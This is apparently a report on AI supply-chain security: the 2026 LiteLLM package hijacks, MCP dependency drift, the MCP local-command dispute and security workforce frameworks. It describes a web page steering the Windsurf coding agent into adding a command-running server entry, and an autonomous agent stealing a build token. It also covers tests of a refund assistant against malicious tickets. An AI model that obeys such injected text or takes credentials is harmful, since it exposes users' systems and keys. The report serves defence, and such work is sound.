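Like OpenRouter, LiteLLM is a gateway to many model providers, but it is open-source software that a company can run itself. The help desk might use it to send simple complaints to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model. The gateway needs a working key for every provider it connects to, and a large company may run all its AI products through the same gateway. This lets the company set spending limits and replace keys in one place, but it also lets a thief find all the keys there. Researchers at the software company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), say that such a package can often also read other sensitive settings of the applications around it.

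On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The attack had begun almost a month earlier at Aqua Security, which makes the vulnerability scanner Trivy. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured build task in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua began replacing its credentials on 1 March but took a few days and did not revoke all the old ones at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials as Aqua created them.

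On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub builds (Datadog Security Labs, *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI*, 2026). A tag is a label that anyone with enough rights can point to different code, so builds that specified an exact version by its tag ran the attackers' code.

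LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their releases for known flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this exposed the company. The build installed Trivy without pinning it, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could read those tokens, and the attackers used one to upload their own packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the malicious code.

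The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no application used LiteLLM. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys and the settings in which programs usually keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own and installed a second program that regularly checked for further instructions.

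Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed it as a dependency.

### Time online and organisations exposed

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI quarantined the packages itself, and the number of downloads also supports its figure. Developers and build systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which gives

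1,700 × 40 = 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, and
1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes.

At the normal rate, 40 minutes would not have produced 119,000 downloads even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. The 119,000 downloads are about 46% of installations over the longer period. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM's installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

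The attack might have lasted longer without a bug in the malware, which started so many processes that some machines ran out of memory. Engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

In August, the security company CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. CloudSEK told SecurityWeek that the figures "describe reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers broke into every organisation listed. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had already appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages did not yet exist. Trivy is the likely source for most of those, so the many headlines that linked the whole list to LiteLLM were misleading. At most, LiteLLM was the first to expose the other 103, although it may have exposed some of the 2,085 again.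 The files came from build systems, so they may leave out developers' laptops.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. In August, Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*).

### Where ordinary controls would have broken the chain

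The attack needed several failures in a row, and conventional security practice covers all of them.

| Step in the attack | Control |
|---|---|
| Aqua's old credentials gave access to the new ones | Revoke all old credentials together |
| LiteLLM's build ran the malicious Trivy | Pin the scanner by hash |
| Trivy could read the publishing tokens | Run scans and releases in separate environments |
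| A stolen token still worked later | Issue a token for each release that expires within minutes |
| Customers installed the new LiteLLM immediately | Lock dependencies by hash, or wait a few days before updating |
| The malware sent keys to an unknown domain | Permit outgoing connections only to listed addresses |

The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because the image's build pinned every dependency. A dependency scanner would have missed the malware, which had not yet been reported, and in this case the attackers got in through the scanner.

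A list of permitted addresses would have been less reliable on the build machines that ran Trivy. If that malware could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. The list would usually have had to allow GitHub, because few build machines can work without it.

### LiteLLM's second hijack

After March, LiteLLM adopted several of these controls. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, short-lived publishing tokens, signed container images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. An attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026, and this time the official container images also contained it.

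*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that somebody at the company put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. The team soon removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did. The attacker logged in with the key on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

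The platform's agents only needed to propose code changes, but the team had given the platform a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. This token could change any repository and did not trigger a second login check. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and switch off the protection on the release system, then pointed that system at a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`.

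LiteLLM normally required the account on the office laptop to approve every release. A few days before the attack, it had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

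The company's own pipeline built and signed the malicious release, so a signature check would have passed. But the build record listed the repository with the extra hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), so a program that compared the recorded source with the expected one should have rejected the container image. If customers had routinely made that check, an attacker with an owner's rights might have found a less conspicuous route.

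The package was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and the container images were available for 154. A customer who waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided both the March and the October releases. A customer who ran the image by a tag such as `latest` or `main-stable` could have received the malicious one without changing anything. Pinning the image by hash would have prevented this.

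### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

Pinning LiteLLM would not protect a team if another package could still install the newest LiteLLM version. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network security company Corelight found this kind of gap in its own lab. An MCP server on an administrator's workstation was pinned to a fixed release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies without anyone touching its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

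Suppose the shop pins version 2.1.0 of a calendar server, which requires "version 3 or later" of a web library. The pin fixes the server's code and this requirement but not the library's version, so a later install can bring in a newer release of the library. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. The server in one of Corelight's examples came with a lock file, but the launcher, `uvx`, ignored it and used the looser requirements to choose versions of about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

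Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most of those starts reused a stored environment. The store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. If builds happen at random times, the chance that a particular one-in-two-days build falls within the 2 hours and 32 minutes of the March attack is

2.53 / 48 ≈ 5.3%.

For ten independent workstations, the chance that at least one is hit is 1 − 0.947¹⁰ ≈ 42%. These figures are rough because real builds cluster in working hours, but they apply each time an attacker hijacks any of the 60 packages.

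In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 widely used JavaScript packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the official MCP development kit for TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, depended on them indirectly. The malware mainly looked for cryptocurrency wallets, but malicious code in the same packages would also give an attacker access to an MCP server's credentials. On Corelight's workstation, the MCP servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

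Hashing the tool definitions detects changed tool descriptions, but it would not reveal this drift, because the server still sends the same text. A software inventory would also go out of date at the next rebuild.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or image build. Fetching at launch is riskier because the server can pick up a malicious package every time it starts, rather than only when somebody installs it or builds its image. The sample was small and not random, so the two-thirds share is not an estimate for all MCP servers.

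Freezing package versions worked in Corelight's test. The team pinned five servers to a commit, installed each once from a hash-locked list, started the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages never changed.

However, a team that freezes a server and then forgets about it avoids a small risk of new malware but accumulates known flaws. When Corelight froze one community server from its lock file, 40 of the server's packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them affected security. James Lagermann, who ran the test, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and installs any necessary updates the next morning.

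### The dispute over starting local servers

MCP's official development kits can also start a server on the user's own machine. The kit runs a command named in the configuration, then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (STDIO). In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a design flaw. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that the kits run any command they receive, without checking it or warning the developer. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit reports an error only after the command has run.

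Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. OX Security says Anthropic considers the STDIO design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that the maintainers of two other libraries, LangChain and FastMCP, also said the behaviour was by design.

Starting a command is harmless when the right person chose it, so the cases depend on who can set the configuration.

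| Who sets the command | Examples | Is the configuration untrusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in the application's code | Any program that starts its own local server | No |
| A visitor who has not logged in | LangFlow, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat | Yes |
| A logged-in user of somebody else's server | Letta, Bisheng | Yes |
| An administrator of their own server | A privately run gateway | No, if they may already run programs there |
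| A model that has read a stranger's text | Windsurf | Yes |

LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, accepted untrusted configuration. A stranger could obtain a session without logging in, submit a configuration and run commands on the server. OX Security found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. The interface of Letta, a platform for agents, offered customers only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones if a customer altered the request. Both are mistakes in the application, much like a web form that passes its text to a command line.

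The agent in Windsurf, a coding application, could edit the file that lists local servers. A malicious web page could therefore get the agent to add an entry, which Windsurf ran without first showing the user the change and giving them a chance to stop it. OX Security also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no action from the user.

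OX Security lists ten products with CVE numbers, including LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623) and Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615), though it gives two products the same number. Three of the ten had fixes when OX published the list. OX also estimates 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, but these figures are a poor guide to how many machines a stranger could attack, because the downloads include those by developers who only ever start a fixed command.

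OX Security wanted the development kits to accept only commands from a list prepared by the developer, or to require a setting that marks the launch as dangerous. The list has to specify the exact arguments as well as the program names. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had a list of permitted program names, and OX Security got round it because a permitted program could itself run other commands. A warning setting would make risky code easier to find, but OX Security's example applies it even to a fixed, harmless command. If every local server needs the setting, developers will soon stop noticing it.

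Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who starts a known program, and no development kit can determine by itself who wrote a configuration. But several development teams made the same mistake, which suggests the default was easy to misuse. A safer default would have taken Anthropic little effort. The help desk's team can avoid the problem in its own program by keeping the full commands in reviewed code and letting staff choose only from a menu.

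### Marketplaces and a server that turned malicious

OX Security also submitted a trial server to 11 MCP marketplaces, sites that list servers for people to install. Nine accepted it. OX Security describes the server as malicious and says the marketplaces did not review it. The test showed that a listing is poor evidence of a safety check, though it did not show that anybody installed the server. This problem has little to do with how MCP starts commands, because a list of permitted commands would let through a malicious package that somebody chose to install.

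The postmark-mcp package let assistants send email through the Postmark service. It worked as advertised until a later version, released in 2025, began copying users' email to an outside address, so careful review at the time of listing would not have caught the problem. Bishop Fox, a security company, concludes that a package with a clean history may not stay clean.

The change came from the package's own publisher, so short-lived publishing tokens and signatures would not have stopped it. Isolation would not have helped much either, because the server needed a working credential and a connection to the email service to function, and it could send the copies through that connection.

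The best way to catch such a change is to compare the new version's code with the old version's before installing it. The email provider's log can also reveal the change later. If the help desk's program addressed a message to one customer but the log lists two recipients, the connector added one.

### Installing a connector at the help desk

These cases suggest a procedure for any package that connects a model to a provider or a tool, illustrated below with the shop's calendar server.

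1. **Review.** The team first asks whether it needs the package at all. If the help desk only has to look up free times, a short program of its own may do the job with far fewer dependencies. Otherwise, a developer reads the connector's code and confirms that the published package matches the public source, since in March only LiteLLM's published package was malicious. The team then keeps a copy in its internal repository.

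2. **Lock by hash.** The team installs the server once from a lock file that covers every dependency, starts the installed program directly and turns off automatic updates. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce such a file, because it records versions without hashes. The team also identifies container images and build tools by hash.

3. **Isolate.** The server runs in its own container, with no access to the developer's files and outgoing connections only to the calendar company. As with a downloaded model, the team tests new versions without network access.

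4. **Limit credentials.** The calendar server gets its own key with access only to the help desk's calendars. A gateway has to hold several keys, so the shop creates separate ones for it, sets a spending limit on each and keeps all publishing and administrator tokens off that machine. The team also records which keys each connector can read. Aqua and LiteLLM both ran into trouble because an old credential still worked after they thought they had dealt with it.

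5. **Update on a schedule.** Once a week, the team builds a new lock file from versions that are at least three days old, examines what changed and tests the result. PyPI recommends such a waiting period together with a check for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. The weekly update is still necessary because some fixes come out long before the public advisory, as with the flaw in Transformers.

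Reviewing the updates takes the most work. Nobody at the shop will read every line of 23 changed packages, but the team can read the changes to the connector itself and check the other packages for new dependencies, new publishers and files that run when Python starts. This check could miss a well-hidden change deep in a dependency, so the server still needs isolation and narrow credentials.

If a malicious version gets through, the team should not just remove the package but disconnect the machine, save the evidence, rebuild the server from a clean image and revoke every credential the old server could read. It should not begin by running `pip` to check the installed version, because LiteLLM warned after the October attack that this starts Python, which runs the malware again.

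## What employers and training frameworks ask of practitioners

To install one calendar connector safely, the shop needs people who can read the connector's code, isolate it, limit its credentials and judge each update. Job postings and workforce surveys give some idea of how many employers want these skills, but most of the figures come from companies that sell security products or training.

### What the job postings measure

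Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a study by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. The consortium searched cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries for keywords that indicate AI skills. From October 2025 to March 2026, an average of 28.5% of postings listed such skills, compared with 14.2% a year earlier.

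The total number of postings grew by 9.5% over the same period. For every 100 postings in the earlier period, there were therefore about 109.5 in the later one:

| Postings | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for AI skills | 14.2 | 31.2 | +120% |
| Not asking for AI skills | 85.8 | 78.3 | −9% |

Since postings without AI skills became fewer, many employers have probably added an AI requirement to jobs they would have advertised anyway.

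The 28.5% doesn't measure demand for people who can secure AI systems. An analyst who uses a model to sort alerts needs AI skills, and so does an engineer who protects the model. The consortium gives more detail for postings that it tagged as related to agents:

| Skill | Share of agent-related postings |
|---|---|
| Automation in Python | 55% |
| Writing prompts and managing context | 46% |
| Security of AI models | 42% |
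| Coordinating agents | 38% |
| Running models in production (machine learning operations) | 34% |
| Retrieval systems | 29% |
| Attacking AI systems to test them | 27% |
| Governing and evaluating models | 24% |

A posting can ask for several of these skills. The 42% for model security is a share of agent-related postings, not all security postings. No row specifically covers where models come from or what tools may do, although employers may include these under model security or coordinating agents.

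Some of the growth rates come from very small numbers. Postings for digital forensics analysts grew by 453%, but the consortium found only 150 to 200 forensics postings with AI skills in each six-month period. In the US, the median advertised salary was 14.9% higher in postings that required AI skills than in cybersecurity postings overall. Cisco calls this a real premium, but comparing two medians can't separate the value of AI skills from differences in seniority, employer or city.

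A job posting also describes only what the employer wants. It doesn't show whether the company hired anyone, whether the new employee had every listed skill, or what they did after starting.

### What the surveys add about training

The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 security managers and recruiters. It found that 54% of organisations had AI governance policies, but only 38% gave staff comprehensive training in AI security. Lack of time was the most common obstacle to training in general, named by 60%.

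The survey's headline finding is weaker than it sounds. SANS announced that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the right skills, but the question asked whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" was the bigger problem. A manager whose team was capable but slightly too busy still had to pick one. More than half of the respondents were in North America, and managers' opinions of their teams can't replace tests of what those teams can do.

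Employers seem to want experience that few of them help people gain. In a separate Cisco survey of 8,000 security leaders in May 2026, 49% said hands-on experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates. 48% said the same of basic technical depth, so the shortage isn't only of AI experience.

The publishers have a commercial interest in these results. Cisco sells security products, consortium members such as Pearson sell training, and SANS sells courses and certifications. SANS therefore benefits from its finding that certifications were the most common way to check skills. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they are better evidence that employers' expectations are changing than that any particular course would help.

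### The AI Security area in the NICE framework

According to SANS, 56% of organisations use a published framework to help define security jobs, either a European one or the NICE Framework. NICE is NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work. It describes work roles through tasks and lists the knowledge and skills those tasks require. It also has competency areas, which group knowledge and skills by subject. NIST (2024) designed these areas to apply across many roles, so the "AI Security" area describes a subject rather than a job.

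NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) listed the contents of the AI Security area for the first time, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. It also changed the area's description, which in version 2.0.0, as listed by CISA, covered securing AI against attacks, containing it and countering its malicious use. The new description covers understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner", which could apply to an office worker using a chatbot as well as an engineer deploying one. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, described the area's planned contents as "a broad, basic set" and expected more specific AI tasks to go into individual work roles.

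The new description doesn't mention model supply chains, data protection or tool protocols, the three subjects that matter most to a team like the help desk's. Other parts of the framework cover the conventional side of each.

| Subject | Nearest wording in the wider NICE framework | What an employer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply chains | "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness" (S0479); "Knowledge of supply chain risk management principles and practices" (K0803) | Can the person trace a model to its publisher and load it safely? |
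| Data protection | "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations" (K0678) | Do they know that a fine-tuned model can reproduce customer records? |
| Tool protocols | The Access Controls area, on managing who may use protected data and resources | Can they limit a tool call that a stranger's text has caused? |

A candidate could satisfy everything in the middle column and still be unable to answer the questions in the right column. NIST publishes the AI Security area's 90 statements as a spreadsheet. An employer who wants to use the area in a job description should search the statements for all three subjects and add whatever is missing.

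The framework also splits these subjects among several places. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, added a work role for managing supply chain risk and new statements for a separate DevSecOps area. A course built only on the AI Security area may therefore leave out much of what the help desk's team needs.

### The Cyber AI Profile in 2026

Unlike NICE, which covers what people should know, NIST's Cyber AI Profile describes what an organisation should achieve. The December 2025 draft, by Megas and colleagues, has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first part applies directly to the help desk's design. According to the National Law Review, the draft urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, agents, access keys, datasets and AI permissions, and to map how data moves between them.

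The draft gave every recommendation a priority from 1 to 3 in each part. By April 2026, NIST preferred to drop these priorities because they might quickly become outdated (*Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, 2026). One alternative was to rate how far each recommendation differs from traditional security, which would have helped employers see where existing staff needed new training. In its sample entry, NIST rated giving AI systems their own traceable identities and credentials as a "minimal" difference.

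NIST also planned to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous. It preferred to state only that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme, and to add in the definition that the existing programme is sufficient. Another proposed definition included a reminder to apply the organisation's usual safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs. The reminder seems worth keeping, because a company can have a good policy on access rights and still forget to apply it to an agent.

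At the end of April, NIST had not completed the first full public draft. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the December version had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another or uses other AI tools. NIST plans a separate volume of controls for agents in its companion series, which it expects to develop through early 2027. Until then, an employer can use the Profile to check its inventory and its division of responsibilities, but will have to write its own requirements for an agent that issues refunds.

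### Whether AI security is a separate specialism

In the plans for that companion series, NIST expects the controls for AI systems to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". On this view, AI security is mostly conventional security applied to new components, and existing teams can learn the rest.

The incidents at LiteLLM and Hugging Face support this position. The attackers got as far as they did because of an unpinned scanner, a key that nobody revoked and workers with access to too many secrets. None of these problems required a specialist in language models to fix. The contents of NICE's AI Security area also support the position. NIST drafted 38 of the area's 90 statements for it and took the other 52 (58%) from elsewhere in the framework. The count does not measure how hard each skill is to learn, but it suggests that an experienced security engineer already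 has a good part of the knowledge.

Only the people who run a service can pin a package or restrict an account. So if a company hires an AI security specialist and everyone else assumes the specialist will handle security, the service may become less safe.

Kyu Kwak, the chief information security officer of Pearson, argues for new roles such as "AI forensics experts or agent security experts", who can analyse complex attacks. Among organisations in the SANS survey that had added roles, 34% had filled a position for an AI or machine learning security specialist. Job titles are weak evidence of a new profession, though, since a company can rename an existing post.

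A better argument for specialists is that evidence about models can falsely reassure someone trained only in conventional security. A backdoor scan can come back clean, a membership test can average 0.50, and a supplier can truthfully call a model "differentially private", while some customers remain badly exposed. To see why, a reviewer needs statistics and a working knowledge of how training changes a model, and a short course is unlikely to teach both. The subject also changes quickly. MCP's access rules went through five versions between November 2024 and July 2026, and an engineer with a full-time job in another area may not keep up.

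*SAFEAI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between. Its method, developed at the research organisation MITRE, keeps NIST's established standards for choosing and assessing controls and adds threats specific to AI. This is probably the right starting point for most companies, because it leaves the existing team in charge and shows where that team needs help.

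Whether a company needs its own specialist then depends on the work it does. A company that rents a model and keeps customer records out of training mainly has to apply controls its engineers already know. If it wants to fine-tune on those records, it should hire an outside specialist to examine the plan and the finished model. A company that trains its own models has enough of this work to employ a specialist permanently.

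Security leaders, too, seem to want both kinds of knowledge. In Cisco's survey, 53% named securing autonomous AI systems as a top entry-level skill for 2030, and 50% named a strong technical foundation with the ability to keep learning.

### Dividing the work on a refund assistant

Suppose the help desk's assistant, which has so far drafted replies for staff to check, will now read support tickets and issue refunds by itself. Refunds above 50 euros still need staff approval. The security work could be divided among four people:

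| Person | Task | What they must understand | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Write the refund function and its limits | Any request from the model may be wrong or caused by an attacker | Keep the limits intact when a stand-in model asks for every possible refund |
| Platform engineer | Run the assistant under its own account, with a way to switch off refunds | Which credentials each process can reach and what stops working without them | Cut off a "compromised" refund connector while the help desk stays open |
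| Data owner | Decide which customer data the assistant may read, store or learn from | Deleting a database record doesn't remove it from logs or weights | Trace an invented customer's data after a deletion request |
| Security reviewer | Decide whether the evidence is good enough to go live | What a test result can and cannot show | Find the faults in a misleading test report |

The developer's exercise should include requests that look harmless one at a time. If a customer paid 80 euros and the model calls the refund function twice for 49 euros, each request is below the limit, but together they come to 98 euros. The function has to count earlier refunds on the same order, and it has to handle two requests that arrive at the same moment and a payment that went through although its confirmation was lost. A developer who only adds "never refund more than the customer paid" to the model's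 instructions fails the exercise.

The examiner tells the platform engineer that the connector has been sending its credentials to a stranger since 14:00. The engineer should respond as they would to any hijacked package, and also list all refunds made since then. Staff should still be able to read tickets and answer customers. If the assistant shares an account with the rest of the help desk, the engineer will have to shut down the whole help desk along with the assistant, and the list will mix the assistant's refunds with staff refunds.

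The data owner is the person responsible for the customer records, perhaps the head of customer service, and doesn't have to be an engineer. The examiner adds an invented customer to the test system, lets the assistant handle two of that customer's tickets, and then sends a deletion request. The data owner has to name every place where the customer's details may remain, including the model provider's logs and any saved training set, and say when each copy will be deleted. A colleague can check the answer by searching the systems. A data owner who lists only the ticket database isn't ready to approve tickets for fine-tuning.

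The reviewer gets a report that 200 malicious tickets produced no improper refund. It contains two planted faults: the refund tool was switched off during half of the tests, and nearly all the tickets are versions of the same attack. A good reviewer notices both and rejects the conclusion. They should also be able to work out that even 200 sound tests with no improper refund would allow an attack success rate of up to about 1.5%.

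All four can practise in the same test environment. Cisco recommends an isolated one with credentials created only for the exercise. Before starting the assistant, the team should write down what the assistant may do and when it must hand over to a person, so that nobody adjusts the rules afterwards to fit what happened.

In a small shop, one person may hold two of these jobs, but the developer shouldn't also be the reviewer. The assistant also needs a single named owner, because it's often unclear which role should handle a problem. For example, the developer may expect the payment service to enforce a daily limit, while the platform engineer thinks the code does it. Cisco suggests that the owner should be able to say what the agent can access, which of its actions are irreversible, and who reviews its mistakes. The refund assistant should have access to only one customer's ticket and orders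 at a time. Its owner should count the messages it sends as irreversible, as well as the refunds, because the shop can't take back a customer's private details once the assistant has sent them to someone else.

The owner could begin with one kind of case, such as lost parcels worth less than 20 euros. For the first few hundred tickets, the assistant would propose a refund and staff would decide without seeing the proposal. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how often the assistant gets ordinary cases wrong, but not how it handles an attacker. The owner therefore also needs the reviewer's tests before letting the assistant issue any refunds.
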